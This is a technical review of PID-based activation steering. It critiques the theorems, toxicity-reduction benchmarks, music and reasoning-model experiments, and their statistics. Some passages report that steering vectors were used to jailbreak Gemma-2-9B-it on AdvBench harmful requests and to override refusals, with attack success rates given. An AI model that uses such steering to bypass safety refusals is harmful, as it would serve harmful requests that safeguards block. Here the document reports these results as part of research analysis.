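Theorem 1 applies when q + M K_i is below 1, which Nguyen and colleagues take to guarantee that a controller with proportional and integral terms (a PI controller) is stable. In that case, the loop remains stable for some positive K_d, and adding the derivative term doesn't change how much of the disturbance the integral term removes. The proof gives an upper limit on K_d, but the limit depends on constants that are hard to calculate for a real model.

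The theorem also needs to assume that layers don't reverse the error. If A is −0.5, so that they do, gains of K_p = 0.5 and K_i = 0.1 easily satisfy the theorem's condition, but the integral term pushes in the wrong direction and the error grows without limit for any value of K_d. Nguyen and colleagues say that the layers in their experiments don't reverse the error along v, so this may not matter much in practice.

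Theorem 2 is the one about overshoot. It says that the first swing under PID control is no larger than under PI control. The main text gives no conditions, but the appendix uses two:

- The error before the peak of the swing must be smooth, meaning that e_v(k−1)/e_v(k) never exceeds some number R.
- The derivative gain must satisfy K_d ≤ (1−q)/((R−1)M).

Together they ensure that the error falls at every layer until the peak. The bound can be tight, because the ratio becomes large when the error is just above zero before crossing it.

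The next part of the proof covers the last step before the peak. The error is still falling, so the derivative term is negative and reduces the correction. This leaves the error less far below zero than it would be without the term. That is correct for a single step if both controllers start it with the same error and the same sum. But the theorem compares two whole runs, and by that step the PI controller's error and sum differ from the PID controller's.

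The table follows both controllers with A = 1, K_p = 0.5, K_i = 0.1 and an initial error of 1.

| Layer | w = 0.1, PI | w = 0.1, PID with K_d = 0.05 | w = 0, PI | w = 0, PID with K_d = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.320 | 0.150 | 0.175 |
| 3 | 0.090 | 0.114 | −0.075 | −0.046 |
| 4 | −0.045 | −0.025 | −0.203 | −0.180 |
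| 6 | −0.155 | −0.151 | **−0.267** | **−0.265** |
| 7 | **−0.160** | **−0.163** | −0.245 | −0.252 |
| 8 | −0.147 | −0.156 | −0.207 | −0.220 |
| 12 | −0.050 | −0.063 | −0.053 | −0.067 |

With the disturbance, the derivative term makes the first swing slightly larger. At layer 6, the PID controller has an error of −0.151 and a sum of 1.90. Its next step would take the error to −0.166 without the derivative term, but the term limits it to −0.163, consistent with the proof. The PI controller's error fell faster in the early layers, so its sum at layer 6 is only 1.82, and its next step takes the error to −0.160.

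Without the disturbance, the derivative term shrinks the first swing by less than 1%, and the error then decays more slowly. By layer 12, the error is about a quarter larger than under PI control.

The theorem also fails without the disturbance used in the first case, which matters because the appendix derives its bound on K_d without one. With K_p = 0.2, K_i = 0.05 and w = 0, the first swing is 0.4405 under PI control and 0.4410 with K_d = 0.03, which is just inside the bound of 0.031. The increase is too small to matter in practice, but it is a counterexample to the theorem that the swing never grows.

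### Why the term can act as inertia

Engineers usually add a derivative term to increase damping, so this result looks odd. It makes more sense if the layers are treated as continuous time and the controller is compared to a weight on a spring. Let S be the accumulated sum of errors. The error is the rate at which S changes, so if S is the weight's position, the error is its velocity and the change in the error is its acceleration. The equation for the error becomes

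(1 + c) S″ + (1 − a) S′ + b S = w

with

- a = A(1 − K_p)
- b = A K_i
- c = A K_d

The control loop behaves like a weight on a spring with friction. The integral gain sets the spring's stiffness. The proportional gain sets the friction because it multiplies the velocity, and the derivative gain adds to the mass because it multiplies the acceleration. Raising the derivative gain alone therefore increases overshoot, just as a heavier weight swings further on the same spring with the same friction.

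The standard measure of this is the damping ratio, and a lower ratio means larger swings:

(1 − a) / (2√(b(1 + c)))

It falls as c rises. For the gains in the table, K_d = 0.05 lowers it from 0.79 to 0.77.

All this depends on the system being first order, meaning that a correction changes the error straight away. In a system that responds late, such as the oil-filled radiator, the derivative term adds to the friction, which is why engineers think of it as damping.

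The continuous picture leaves out one thing. The derivative term uses the change over the layer just completed, so its effect arrives one layer late. If the error swings slowly, the delay hardly matters and the term behaves like mass. If the error reverses within a few layers, the delay turns part of the term into friction. Working through the layer-by-layer equation gives an exact dividing line for a small K_d. The term makes the swings die out faster only if

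b > (1 − a)/2

When A is positive, the PI loop is stable as long as b is below 1 − a. So the derivative term helps the error settle when the integral gain is more than half of the largest stable value, and slows settling when the gain is smaller.

| A | K_p | K_i | K_d | w | b > (1 − a)/2? | First swing, PI | First swing, PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | No | 0.160 | 0.163 |
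| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | No | 0.267 | 0.265 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0 | No | 0.4405 | 0.4410 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | Yes | 0.730 | 0.710 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0 | Yes | 0.878 | 0.840 |

The dividing line concerns how fast the swings die out and doesn't determine the size of the first swing, as the second row shows. Still, the derivative term usefully reduces overshoot only in the last two rows, where the overshoot is already large.

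### What the measured curves add

Nguyen and colleagues plotted the projected error for the randomly initialised 150-layer model and for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. With the integral term added, the error dipped well below zero before recovering. Adding the derivative term as well made the dip much shallower, and the error still settled near zero. This improvement is far larger than any in the table.

Real layers differ from the one-number model in ways that could explain it. Skifstad and colleagues found that a transformer layer behaves almost linearly around a typical activation, and that the matrix describing this behaviour changes little from one prompt to another. This supports using a linear model, but the matrix differs at every layer and magnifies some directions much more than others. The same K_i can therefore have a weak effect in one direction and a strong effect in another. Activations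 would swing furthest and fastest in the directions with the strongest magnification, and the derivative term damps those swings.

Error at right angles to v in one layer can also produce error along v in the next, but the scalar equation in the paper's appendix assumes that only error along v matters. A dip in the projected curve may therefore come partly from error that began in other directions, and we can't use the theorem to predict how the derivative term will affect that part.

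The curves are reasonable evidence that the derivative term reduces overshoot in those two models at the gains used, but they don't support a general rule. Adding a small derivative term to a weak integral term could make the error settle more slowly.

### Does overshoot harm the text?

When e_v is negative, the average steered activation has gone past the average target activation. In a toxicity test, the next layer would receive activations that represent the text as less toxic than ordinary harmless text. This overshoot could affect the output even if later layers bring the error back to zero, because attention at the middle layers carries information from those activations to later tokens.

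Three studies add to the earlier evidence that pushing too far harms text when nothing brings the activation back:

- *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gives an example in which a steering strength of 5 suppressed the past tense, as intended, but brought in future-tense phrasing that derailed the answer. The automatic check still passed it.
- *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that coherence fell when researchers suppressed a personality trait too strongly in Qwen2.5-7B, and fell sooner and more steeply when they amplified one.
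- *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) comes closest to measuring the link. It tracks how far activations move along the steering direction as the strength rises, together with how natural the unsteered model finds the resulting text. When steering for compassion, one of its three methods lengthened answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high strengths.

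These experiments vary the overall strength, so they can't distinguish temporary overshoot from steering that is too strong. Prokopiou and colleagues did observe overshoot in the output of their music model, where the controller runs along the generated sequence. After they steered the pitch up and then back down, it ended about 7.5 semitones below the unsteered music.

For control across layers, the only direct evidence is one comparison by Nguyen and colleagues. They jailbroke Gemma-2-9B-it with K_i at 0.056, the value their theory gives for the fastest convergence. Raising K_d from 0 to 0.01 increased the success rate from 76.61% to 78.53%. They suggest that the derivative term reduced overshoot, which had been hurting performance.

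The comparison is weak evidence. The held-out test set contains 104 requests, a fifth of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, so the improvement is about two requests. Nguyen and colleagues also don't report how much the error overshot in these runs. In the one-number model, with K_p at 1 and A set to 4.35 (the largest magnification consistent with the stability range they give for this model), the change in K_d would reduce the first swing only from 0.244 to 0.235.

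The jailbreaking method makes reduced overshoot a less likely explanation for a higher success rate. It keeps only one direction from all the vectors it computes, so an overshoot while computing them can't push an activation too far during generation. A better direction would raise the success rate whether or not overshoot was involved.

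## Does PID steering across layers beat fixed coefficients in experiments?

In Nguyen and colleagues' toxicity test, PID steering produced the least toxic text on both models. However, more than half of its lead over ordinary mean-difference steering came from sequential estimation, which doesn't need the integral and derivative terms. The remaining lead is fairly convincing on one model and could be chance on the other. No published experiment compares PID steering with a fixed coefficient tuned with equal effort.

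### The toxicity test

Nguyen and colleagues had Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B continue 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations from language models. A classifier built on RoBERTa, a smaller language model, then labelled each continuation toxic or non-toxic. The figures below are averages over ten runs.

| Toxic continuations, by the classifier | Gemma2-2B | Llama3-8B |
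|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17% ± 0.32 | 5.80% |
| Mean-AcT, non-sequential | 1.12% ± 0.23 | 1.78% ± 0.33 |
| Mean-AcT, sequential | 0.68% ± 0.21 | 1.21% ± 0.41 |
| PID-AcT, sequential | 0.51% ± 0.21 | 0.72% ± 0.49 |
| *Gain from sequential estimation* | 0.44 points | 0.57 points |
| *Further gain from PID vectors* | 0.17 points | 0.49 points |

PID-AcT is sequential Mean-AcT with PID vectors in place of the mean differences, so only the last row tests the controller. Sequential estimation accounts for 72% of PID-AcT's lead over non-sequential Mean-AcT on Gemma and 54% on Llama. The PID vectors account for the rest, which is fewer than two continuations in a thousand on Gemma and about five in a thousand on Llama.

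Two language models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and the much larger QVQ-72B-Preview from Alibaba's Qwen team, also judged the continuations. To look for side effects, Nguyen and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. They measured the steered model's perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences, and used Mistral-7B to measure the perplexity of the steered model's own output. They also tested the steered models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

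| Measure | Gemma: no steering | Gemma: sequential Mean-AcT | Gemma: PID-AcT | Llama: no steering | Llama: sequential Mean-AcT | Llama: PID-AcT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, Llama judge | 13.42% | 3.23% | 2.90% | 15.00% | 5.09% | 4.36% |
| Toxic, QVQ judge | 14.17% | 3.70% | 3.40% | 15.81% | 5.73% | 4.90% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia | 13.98 | 14.92 | 15.22 | 9.06 | 9.83 | 9.56 |
| Perplexity of output | 6.68 | 6.97 | 7.02 | 5.68 | 5.71 | 6.08 |
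| MMLU accuracy | 53.1% | 51.8% | 51.3% | 65.3% | 64.2% | 64.5% |

PID-AcT ranks first on both models according to the classifier and both judges. It produces 25% fewer toxic continuations than sequential Mean-AcT on Gemma and 40% fewer on Llama by the classifier's count, but only 8% to 15% fewer by the judges' counts.

PID-AcT cuts toxicity by up to 8.2 times on Gemma and 8.1 times on Llama when the classifier measures it. By the judges' scores, the reduction is a factor of 3.2 to 4.6 compared with no steering. The paper incorrectly describes the larger reductions as holding under both kinds of evaluation.

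The side effects are modest. On Gemma, PID-AcT does slightly worse than sequential Mean-AcT on Wikipedia perplexity, MMLU and output perplexity. On Llama, it does better on Wikipedia perplexity and MMLU but worse on output perplexity.

### Could the differences be chance?

The ± figures are probably standard deviations across runs. If each continuation has a 0.68% chance of being toxic, the toxic share of a batch of 1,000 has a standard deviation of 0.26 points, close to the ± 0.21 in the table. For unsteered Gemma, the Llama judge's score is 13.42% ± 1.08, and the same calculation gives 1.08.

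If so, the averages are more precise than the ± figures suggest, because averaging ten independent runs divides the standard deviation by √10. The gap of 0.17 points on Gemma is then 1.8 standard errors, and the gap of 0.49 points on Llama is 2.4. If the two methods were equally good, gaps at least this large would appear about 9% of the time on Gemma and 3% on Llama. The gains from sequential estimation are much clearer, at 4.5 and 3.4 standard errors.

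If the ± figures are already standard errors, PID's gains shrink to 0.6 and 0.8 standard errors, which would be weak evidence of an improvement. The runs may also be less independent than this calculation assumes. If they all used the same 1,000 prompts, averaging them would reduce the randomness from text generation but not from the choice of prompts.

(The QVQ spreads must measure something else. PID-AcT's score on Gemma is 3.40% ± 0.04, while fresh batches of 1,000 continuations would vary by nearly 0.6. Perhaps QVQ judged the same text several times.)

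### How the fixed methods got their strengths

Nguyen and colleagues closely follow the experimental setup of Rodríguez and colleagues. For each method with an adjustable strength, Rodríguez and colleagues tried a range of values and applied the method to different parts of the layers. They reported the strength that gave the lowest classifier toxicity while raising Wikipedia perplexity by less than 1.

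This gave strengths for ActAdd of 0.5 on Gemma and 0.3 on Llama. For ITI-C, which adds a direction taken from a linear classifier trained to separate toxic from non-toxic text, the best strengths were 8 and 3. Mean-AcT and its relative Linear-AcT did best at 1 on both models.

Nguyen and colleagues presumably took their results for ActAdd, ITI-C and AURA, a method that dampens neurons associated with toxicity, from Rodríguez and colleagues' earlier paper. The classifier scores, listed as ten-run results, match the earlier five-run scores to two decimal places, including the spreads, and ten new runs would be unlikely to match so exactly. ActAdd and ITI-C therefore did get some tuning.

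The earlier paper also helps explain why ActAdd did so much worse than non-sequential Mean-AcT, which has the same formula. ActAdd computes its vector from the last token of each prompt in a single pair, while Mean-AcT averages over all the tokens in hundreds of sentences. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which also adds a mean difference computed from a whole dataset, scored 1.20%, close to Mean-AcT. ActAdd's poor result is therefore weak evidence against fixed coefficients in general.

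ITI-C is the strongest of the older fixed-coefficient methods, with 0.74% on Gemma and 1.60% on Llama. PID-AcT beats both figures, but it also uses different vectors and applies them sequentially, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the controller.

For Mean-AcT, Nguyen and colleagues ran their own tests, and their results differ from the original ones. The table sets both versions beside PID-AcT.

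| Sequential method | Gemma: classifier | Gemma: Llama judge | Gemma: rise in Wikipedia perplexity | Llama: classifier | Llama: Llama judge | Llama: rise in Wikipedia perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-AcT, Rodríguez and colleagues | 0.54% ± 0.44 | 4.10% | 0.23 | 1.38% ± 0.17 | 5.60% | 0.49 |
| Mean-AcT, Nguyen and colleagues | 0.68% ± 0.21 | 3.23% | 0.94 | 1.21% ± 0.41 | 5.09% | 0.77 |
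| PID-AcT, Nguyen and colleagues | 0.51% ± 0.21 | 2.90% | 1.24 | 0.72% ± 0.49 | 4.36% | 0.50 |

On Gemma, PID-AcT beats the original Mean-AcT result by only 0.03 points on the classifier's scores, but by more than a point on the judge's. It also raises perplexity about five times as much as Mean-AcT does. Its rise of 1.24 would have disqualified it under the limit of 1 that Rodríguez and colleagues used to choose the baselines' strengths.

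The Llama result is stronger. PID-AcT has about half the classifier toxicity of the original Mean-AcT at almost the same perplexity, and it has lower toxicity and perplexity than the newer Mean-AcT run.

Nguyen and colleagues don't give a strength for Mean-AcT in their description of the experiment, but it was probably 1, since they follow the earlier setup. PID-AcT had three gains to adjust, and they tried many combinations on Gemma using the same two kinds of toxicity score.

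This difference in tuning matters because the integral term can make PID vectors push harder than mean differences, but raising the fixed strength could also make mean differences push harder. In the one-number model with A = 1 and a constant disturbance, raising K_p from 1 to 1.5 cuts the residual error by a third without an integral term.

Mean-AcT can also work best at a strength other than 1. When Rodríguez and colleagues used it to make Gemma write about chosen concepts, the concepts appeared most often at a strength of about 2.5.

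A higher fixed strength might not have helped much on Gemma, where sequential Mean-AcT already raised perplexity by 0.94 and had almost reached the limit. On Llama, PID-AcT lowered both toxicity and Wikipedia perplexity compared with sequential Mean-AcT, whereas a higher fixed strength would probably have lowered toxicity but raised perplexity. The Llama result is therefore the best evidence that the integral and derivative terms have an effect that a larger coefficient can't reproduce.

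Neither paper reports a direct test. Such a test would try as many strengths for sequential Mean-AcT as there were settings tried for the three PID gains, choose each method's best setting on one set of prompts, and compare the methods on another set at equal perplexity.

### Image styles and refusals

Nguyen and colleagues also steered FLUX.1 Schnell, a model that generates images from text in four steps, towards two visual styles, cyberpunk and steampunk. They computed the vectors from 2,048 image captions, using the plain captions as source examples and the same captions plus words describing the style as target examples. They generated images for 512 other captions at steering strengths from 0 to 1.

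Both scores came from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. The style score compared how well an image matched "a picture of cyberpunk" with how well it matched "a picture of something". The content score measured how well the image still matched its caption.

At strengths from 0.4 to 0.8, PID-AcT scored higher than Mean-AcT on style and slightly lower on content. Somewhat stronger steering with Mean-AcT would also raise style and slightly lower content, so Mean-AcT at 0.8 might match PID-AcT at 0.6 on both.

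To rule that out, Nguyen and colleagues would need to compare how much content each method loses at the same level of style. They instead plot the methods at the same strength, so readers can't tell whether a vector is better or just longer. A lead only in the middle of the range is also less useful to someone using the model if increasing the strength gives the same picture.

PID steering scored 1.6 to 5.8 points higher than the plain mean difference on a refusal-related test of the five models in Nguyen and colleagues' main table.

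### Music: a replication with 12 sublayers

Prokopiou and colleagues repeated the layer-wise method on the Multitrack Music Transformer, which writes music as a sequence of notes. Each of its six layers has an attention part and a small network, and they treated these 12 parts as separate steps for the controller. They steered either the average pitch or the average length of the notes, using mean differences between 1,280 high and 1,280 low examples of each.

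As in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, proportional control left a residual error, and adding the integral term removed it within the 12 steps. This supports the control theory on a much shallower model, but it is less clear whether the music improved.

Prokopiou and colleagues measured musical quality with a degradation score, where lower is better. The score adds up the differences between the steered music and the training corpus in note variety, fit to a scale and rhythmic regularity. They report that PID control reduced degradation by 17% to 47% compared with the proportional term alone. Their full results cover nine choices of sublayers to steer, each averaged over both attributes and two strengths.

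| Sublayers steered | Number | Degradation, proportional only | Degradation, PID | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12 | 3.21 | 2.65 | −17% |
| Middle and deep | 8 | 3.62 | 3.07 | −15% |
| Attention parts | 6 | 3.77 | 3.59 | −5% |
| Small networks | 6 | 5.16 | 5.60 | +9% |
| Deep | 4 | 4.46 | 3.19 | −28% |
| Middle | 4 | 9.61 | 8.07 | −16% |
| Shallow | 4 | 7.15 | 7.49 | +5% |
| Sublayer 10 only | 1 | 6.23 | 3.32 | −47% |
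| Sublayer 11 only | 1 | 6.42 | 4.45 | −31% |

The improvement is between 17% and 47% for only four of the nine choices. It is smaller for three, and PID control did worse than proportional control for the other two.

The largest improvement is the hardest to attribute to feedback, because feedback can't operate when the controller steers only one sublayer. The integral term can still change the vector, because its sum can include mean differences from earlier sublayers. So PID may have produced a better vector for sublayer 10, but we would need to compare it with other fixed vectors and strengths to know whether control theory contributed much to the improvement.

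The samples are also small, with 25 pieces per condition in the layer-wise tests of pitch. PID control lowered the degradation score from 5.6 to 5.0 at a strength of 1, and from 9.2 to 9.0 at a strength of 2. The score fell more, from 5.2 to 3.6, when steering towards lower pitch at a strength of −1.

This score can vary widely between samples. In the same paper's token-wise experiments, several batches of 20 pieces with apparently identical settings had average degradation scores ranging from 0.07 to 3.54. Those experiments used a different steering method, so the noise may differ somewhat, but a range this wide casts doubt on an improvement of 0.6 in a sample of 25.

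Fréchet Music Distance, a second quality measure, gave mixed results. It compares a whole set of generated pieces with the corpus, and lower is again better. For pitch, with 40 pieces per condition, proportional control scored better than PID control at all four strengths. At a strength of 1, for example, proportional control scored 490 and PID control scored 506. Prokopiou and colleagues suggest that the PID vectors steer more strongly and so move the music further from the corpus. For note length, PID control was better by 16 points at a strength of 1 and by 8 points at 1.5, but had no advantage at 0.5 or 2.

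The comparison by Prokopiou and colleagues has one strength that the toxicity test lacks. They searched 150 combinations of gains for each attribute, including five that used the proportional term alone at different values of K_p. The best combination used all three terms for both pitch and note length. But only five of the 150 combinations tested proportional control alone, and with 25 pieces per combination, the best score was probably partly due to luck.

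### An independent test on language models

Skifstad and colleagues used stored PID vectors as a baseline for their closed-loop controller. They set the controller's gains with a linear quadratic regulator, which balances errors against corrections and uses a linear approximation of each layer to predict how a correction will affect later layers.

They report that this controller outperformed the baseline steering methods at reducing toxicity, improving truthfulness, overriding refusals and making a model write about chosen concepts. PID steering was therefore no longer the best controller in the comparison, but this doesn't show that a fixed coefficient beats it.

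Stored PID vectors performed poorly compared with the online PID controller on Qwen-2.5-14B, which is more worrying. Nguyen and colleagues tested toxicity only on Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B, so their good results may not extend to other models. The PID gains may also have suited one controller better than the other.

The comparison also shares a weakness with the earlier ones, because the group proposing a method decides how much tuning each competitor gets. Skifstad and colleagues set the weights on errors and corrections in their own controller by experiment. A method with more settings to adjust has more chances to do well on the test its designers choose than a baseline run only at its default setting.

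## What happens when the controller runs from token to token?

A controller that runs from token to token can measure how the model responds to a particular prompt and adjust the steering before the model finishes its answer. The stored PID vectors of Nguyen and colleagues don't use such feedback during generation. Four recent systems do, and their results suggest that choosing which tokens to steer helps. The results give little support for the integral term, and none of the four papers shows that feedback outperforms a carefully tuned fixed strength.

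### A signal to read at every step

A model answering a single prompt has no source and target examples to compare, so a token-wise controller needs a simpler error signal. It usually measures one number at each step and compares it with a setpoint. The direction of the steering vector stays the same, and the controller adjusts only how strongly or how often the vector is added.

Prokopiou and colleagues use such a controller for music, and *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* uses one for a robot arm. Bharadwaj (2025) uses one in *STU-PID* to cut repetition from a model's mathematical reasoning. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) use one in *Right Token, Right Time* to decide which tokens to steer, a method they call Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS).

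| System | What the controller measures | What it sets | One step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | Average activity of 32 features inside the model | Steering strength | One musical event |
| STU-PID | Estimated probability that recent reasoning is redundant | Steering strength | One token |
| Robot arm | Height or speed of the arm | The value of ten neurons | One movement |
| CLABS | How far the activation extends along the steering vector | Probability of steering the token | One token |

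Only the robot controller measures the behaviour that people want to change. The other controllers measure a proxy inside the model, which can reach its setpoint without improving the music or the answer.

The feedback in CLABS is also indirect, because steering can change the controller's next reading only by making the model pick a different token. The controller reads the activation at one layer and then steers at that same layer, so the steering affects only the layers above. For the next token, the model computes the activation at that layer from the text so far and from its earlier results at lower layers, which the steering never reached. The music controller's formulas, as written, have the same property.

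### Music: weak steering that disappears

The music controller works through a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from it. Each number measures one feature, which ideally corresponds to one recognisable property of the music. Here the autoencoder turns 512 numbers into 4,096 features, and a top-K rule keeps the 128 largest and sets the rest to zero.

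Prokopiou and colleagues steer by adding λv to the list of features. Here λ is the steering strength, and v is a steering vector made of features that distinguish, say, high music from low. They then apply the top-K rule again and rebuild the activation. They steer at only one of the 12 sublayers because steering several at once through autoencoders ruined the music.

Applying the top-K rule a second time can remove the effect of steering. Suppose the rule keeps two features, the current list is (5, 3, 0, 0), and v adds 4λ to the last entry. At λ = 0.5, that entry becomes 2, which ranks third, so the rule removes it and the output is the same as without steering. At λ = 0.8, it becomes 3.2 and ranks second, so the steered feature's output jumps from 0 to 3.2 and the second feature drops from 3 to 0.

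This is a problem when the pitch should rise gradually. When Prokopiou and colleagues slowly increased λ on a fixed schedule, the main target features stayed at zero during the ramp and then switched on in a single step.

The paper describes strengths below 1 as too weak to get past the rule, but its tests suggest the cutoff is less sharp. A fixed strength of 0.5 raised the average note length from 8.0 to 12.3 ticks (the model's unit of time). In another test, the smallest strength that got at least one target feature past the rule averaged 0.01. Different features probably get through at different strengths.

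The controller tracks the 32 features with the largest weights in v. Their average activity is a(t), and the setpoint m(t) rises smoothly from 0 to 2 over the first 64 steps:

m(t) = 1 − cos(πt/64)

After that it stays at 2. The rest of the controller is a PID law with limits:

- e(t) = m(t) − a(t)
- I(t) = I(t−1) + e(t), kept between −10 and 10
- λ(t) = K_p e(t) + K_i I(t−1) + K_d (e(t) − e(t−1)), kept between 0 and 3

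K_p is 1 and K_d is 0.01. K_i is 0.05 for pitch and 0.025 for note length. While the top-K rule deletes the steering, the features stay near zero and the errors add up. This is meant to raise λ until the features pass the top-K rule.

### The cap on the integral leaves a residual error

When the controller raises pitch, λ settles at about 1.15. The accumulated error is capped at 10, so with K_i at 0.05 the integral term can contribute at most 0.5. The proportional term has to supply the other 0.65, which requires an error of 0.65 because K_p is 1. The features therefore settle about a third below their setpoint of 2.

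A positive error of 0.65 brings the integral sum to its cap within 16 steps. After that, the controller acts as a proportional controller with an added constant of 0.5, like the constants that operators once adjusted by hand. In the layer-wise experiments on the same model, the integral term did remove the residual error.

Prokopiou and colleagues tested the terms separately and reported the average strength each version used:

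| Terms used | Average λ |
|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.664 |
| Proportional and integral | 1.136 |
| All three | 1.158 |

They conclude that the integral term is essential because the proportional term alone is too weak to get past the threshold. The figures don't support this very well. With K_p at 1, the proportional controller's strength equals its error, so the features fell short of the setpoint by 0.664 on average. The setpoint is 2 for most of a piece, so the features averaged about 1.3 rather than zero, and much of the steering evidently got past the threshold.

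The integral term could have supplied at most 0.5 of the average steering strength of 1.136, so the average shortfall was still at least 0.636. If the test used the same gains as the main experiment, the integral term increased the steering strength by 71% but cut the shortfall by no more than 4%. That would make sense if steering affects the readings only through the notes the model has already chosen. The reported results cover strength, not pitch or quality, so they don't show whether the extra strength improved the music.

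The derivative term has little effect here because its gain is 0.01, so even a change of 1 in the error would alter λ by only 0.01.

### Better for pitch, worse for note length

Prokopiou and colleagues compared the controller to a fixed steering strength of 3.0, using 40 pieces per condition. Lower values are better for both degradation and Fréchet Music Distance.

| Measure | No steering | Fixed λ = 3.0 | PID |
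|---|---|---|---|
| Raising pitch: average pitch (semitones) | 68.8 | 72.3 | 72.7 |
| Raising pitch: degradation | 1.73 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Lowering pitch: average pitch (semitones) | 67.9 | 44.9 | 44.0 |
| Lengthening notes: average length (ticks) | 8.0 | 22.2 | 18.9 |
| Lengthening notes: degradation | 3.05 | 2.84 | 8.45 |
| Shortening notes: average length (ticks) | 7.7 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Fréchet Music Distance, pitch | 381.5 | 487.7 | 461.9 |
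| Fréchet Music Distance, note length | 385.3 | 525.9 | 501.2 |

The PID controller raised pitch as well as the fixed strength did, with an average λ of 1.15, which is 62% lower than the fixed value. Its degradation score was also lower, but the 95% intervals overlap (0.33 to 0.62 for PID, 0.47 to 0.85 for the fixed strength), and the gap of 0.19 is small compared with the variation between batches that the paper reports. The unsteered music had the worst score, 1.73, so the score is an odd measure of damage from steering.

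A fixed strength of 3.0 is also a weak baseline. A constant λ of 1.15 would use 62% less steering too, and might give the same improvement. Prokopiou and colleagues don't report that test for pitch, but they compare the controller with a delayed fixed strength, which stays at zero for the first 64 steps and then switches on. Its degradation score was 0.32, against 0.07 for the controller, but its strength averaged 2.49, so it too steered much more strongly than the controller.

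They ran a matched-strength test for lengthening notes, a task the controller had done badly. Scale consistency is the share of notes that fit a single musical scale.

| Raising note length | Average length (ticks) | Scale consistency | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed λ = 0.5 | 12.3 | 95.1% | 1.59 |
| Fixed λ = 1.0 | 21.2 | 91.3% | 2.89 |
| Fixed λ = 1.5 | 22.4 | 93.2% | 1.88 |
| Fixed λ = 2.0 | 22.8 | 91.1% | 4.12 |
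| Fixed λ = 3.0 | 24.4 | 93.7% | 5.80 |
| PID, average λ about 1.0 | 18.9 | 84.7% | 8.45 |

A fixed strength of 1.0 lengthened the notes more than the controller did and kept more of them in the scale. A fixed strength of 1.5 did better still. Feedback made the results worse in this case, and the average strength can't explain why.

Rapid changes in strength don't explain it either. Prokopiou and colleagues held λ constant for 4, 8 or 16 steps between updates, and scale consistency stayed between 84% and 86%. They attribute the problem to the integral term building up over a piece. But with K_i at 0.025 and the sum capped at 10, the integral term can move λ by at most 0.25 either way, while λ had a standard deviation of about 0.75 within a piece. Most of that variation must come from the proportional term. Their tests of other gains support this. Halving K_p cut degradation to 2.74, though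 the notes were also shorter, at 15.1 ticks. Varying K_i from half to twice its usual value left degradation between 6.2 and 9.2.

The controller did better in some tests that steered pitch and note length together. With no opening passage, its degradation was 0.47, against 2.19 for the fixed strength. When the model continued an existing passage while changing both attributes, each method had the lower degradation in two of four cases. These tests used 20 pieces each. In the controller's best case, its degradation was 1.92 against 4.30, but it also moved the pitch less far from the original passage than the fixed strength did.

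Prokopiou and colleagues also steered an attribute away from its starting value and then back again. Steering back recovered 46% to 74% of the change in three of the four cases, compared with 36% to 62% when they just switched steering off. In the fourth case, it recovered 15%, compared with 7%. A single fixed strength can't steer in both directions, as they say, but someone could reverse the steering vector at a set time without measuring anything, and they didn't try that.

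### Shorter reasoning in STU-PID

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and they often recheck or restate steps they have already finished. Bharadwaj tried to reduce this repetition by steering DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The steering vector is the average activation on useful stretches of reasoning minus the average on redundant ones.

A simple classifier, which Bharadwaj trained on 100 labelled examples, uses the average activation over a 24-token chunk to estimate the probability that the chunk is redundant. The error signal is this estimate minus the setpoint of 0.3. This reverses the usual order of subtraction because steering is meant to lower the estimate.

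The strength α follows

α(t) = α(t−1) + K_P e(t) + K_I Σe + K_D (e(t) − e(t−1))

and stays between 0 and 0.40. An ordinary PID controller would set the strength to the sum of the last three terms. This one adds that sum to the previous strength, so each term does a different job from the one its name suggests. Adding K_P e at every step produces a running sum of errors, which is integral control. Adding the changes in the error gives back the error itself, so the "derivative" term acts as a proportional one. The "integral" term becomes a sum of sums. There is no derivative action.

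The paper's step-by-step procedure adds another condition, updating α only when the error is above 0.20, which means a redundancy estimate above 0.5. The error is therefore positive at every update, and at the gains used the strength can only rise. Bharadwaj says the controller reduces the strength when redundancy is low, but the procedure as printed doesn't allow this.

The controller also adjusts α for only 60 tokens, starting after the first 80, and the last value then stays in place for the rest of the answer. If the redundancy estimate stayed at 0.8 throughout that window, α would reach its cap after 35 tokens. In practice, the method uses an early part of the answer to choose one strength for each problem. This is far from continuous feedback, but it could still be useful because the best strength differs between prompts.

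In the June 2025 version of the paper, Bharadwaj tested the method on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions:

| | Correct answers | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 81% | 1,152 |
| STU-PID | 87% | 784 |

The 32% drop in length is large, but the gain in accuracy is six problems, or 1.2 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent samples. Part of this gain may come from the limit of 2,048 tokens per answer, because a shorter solution is more likely to finish within the limit.

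Bharadwaj claims in the abstract that STU-PID outperforms static steering, but the results compare it only with the unsteered model. The paper mentions SEAL, an earlier method that steers against redundant reasoning with a fixed strength, but doesn't run it on these problems. It also doesn't test the controller's terms separately, so the steering vector alone may explain the improvement.

### Robots: a setpoint out of reach

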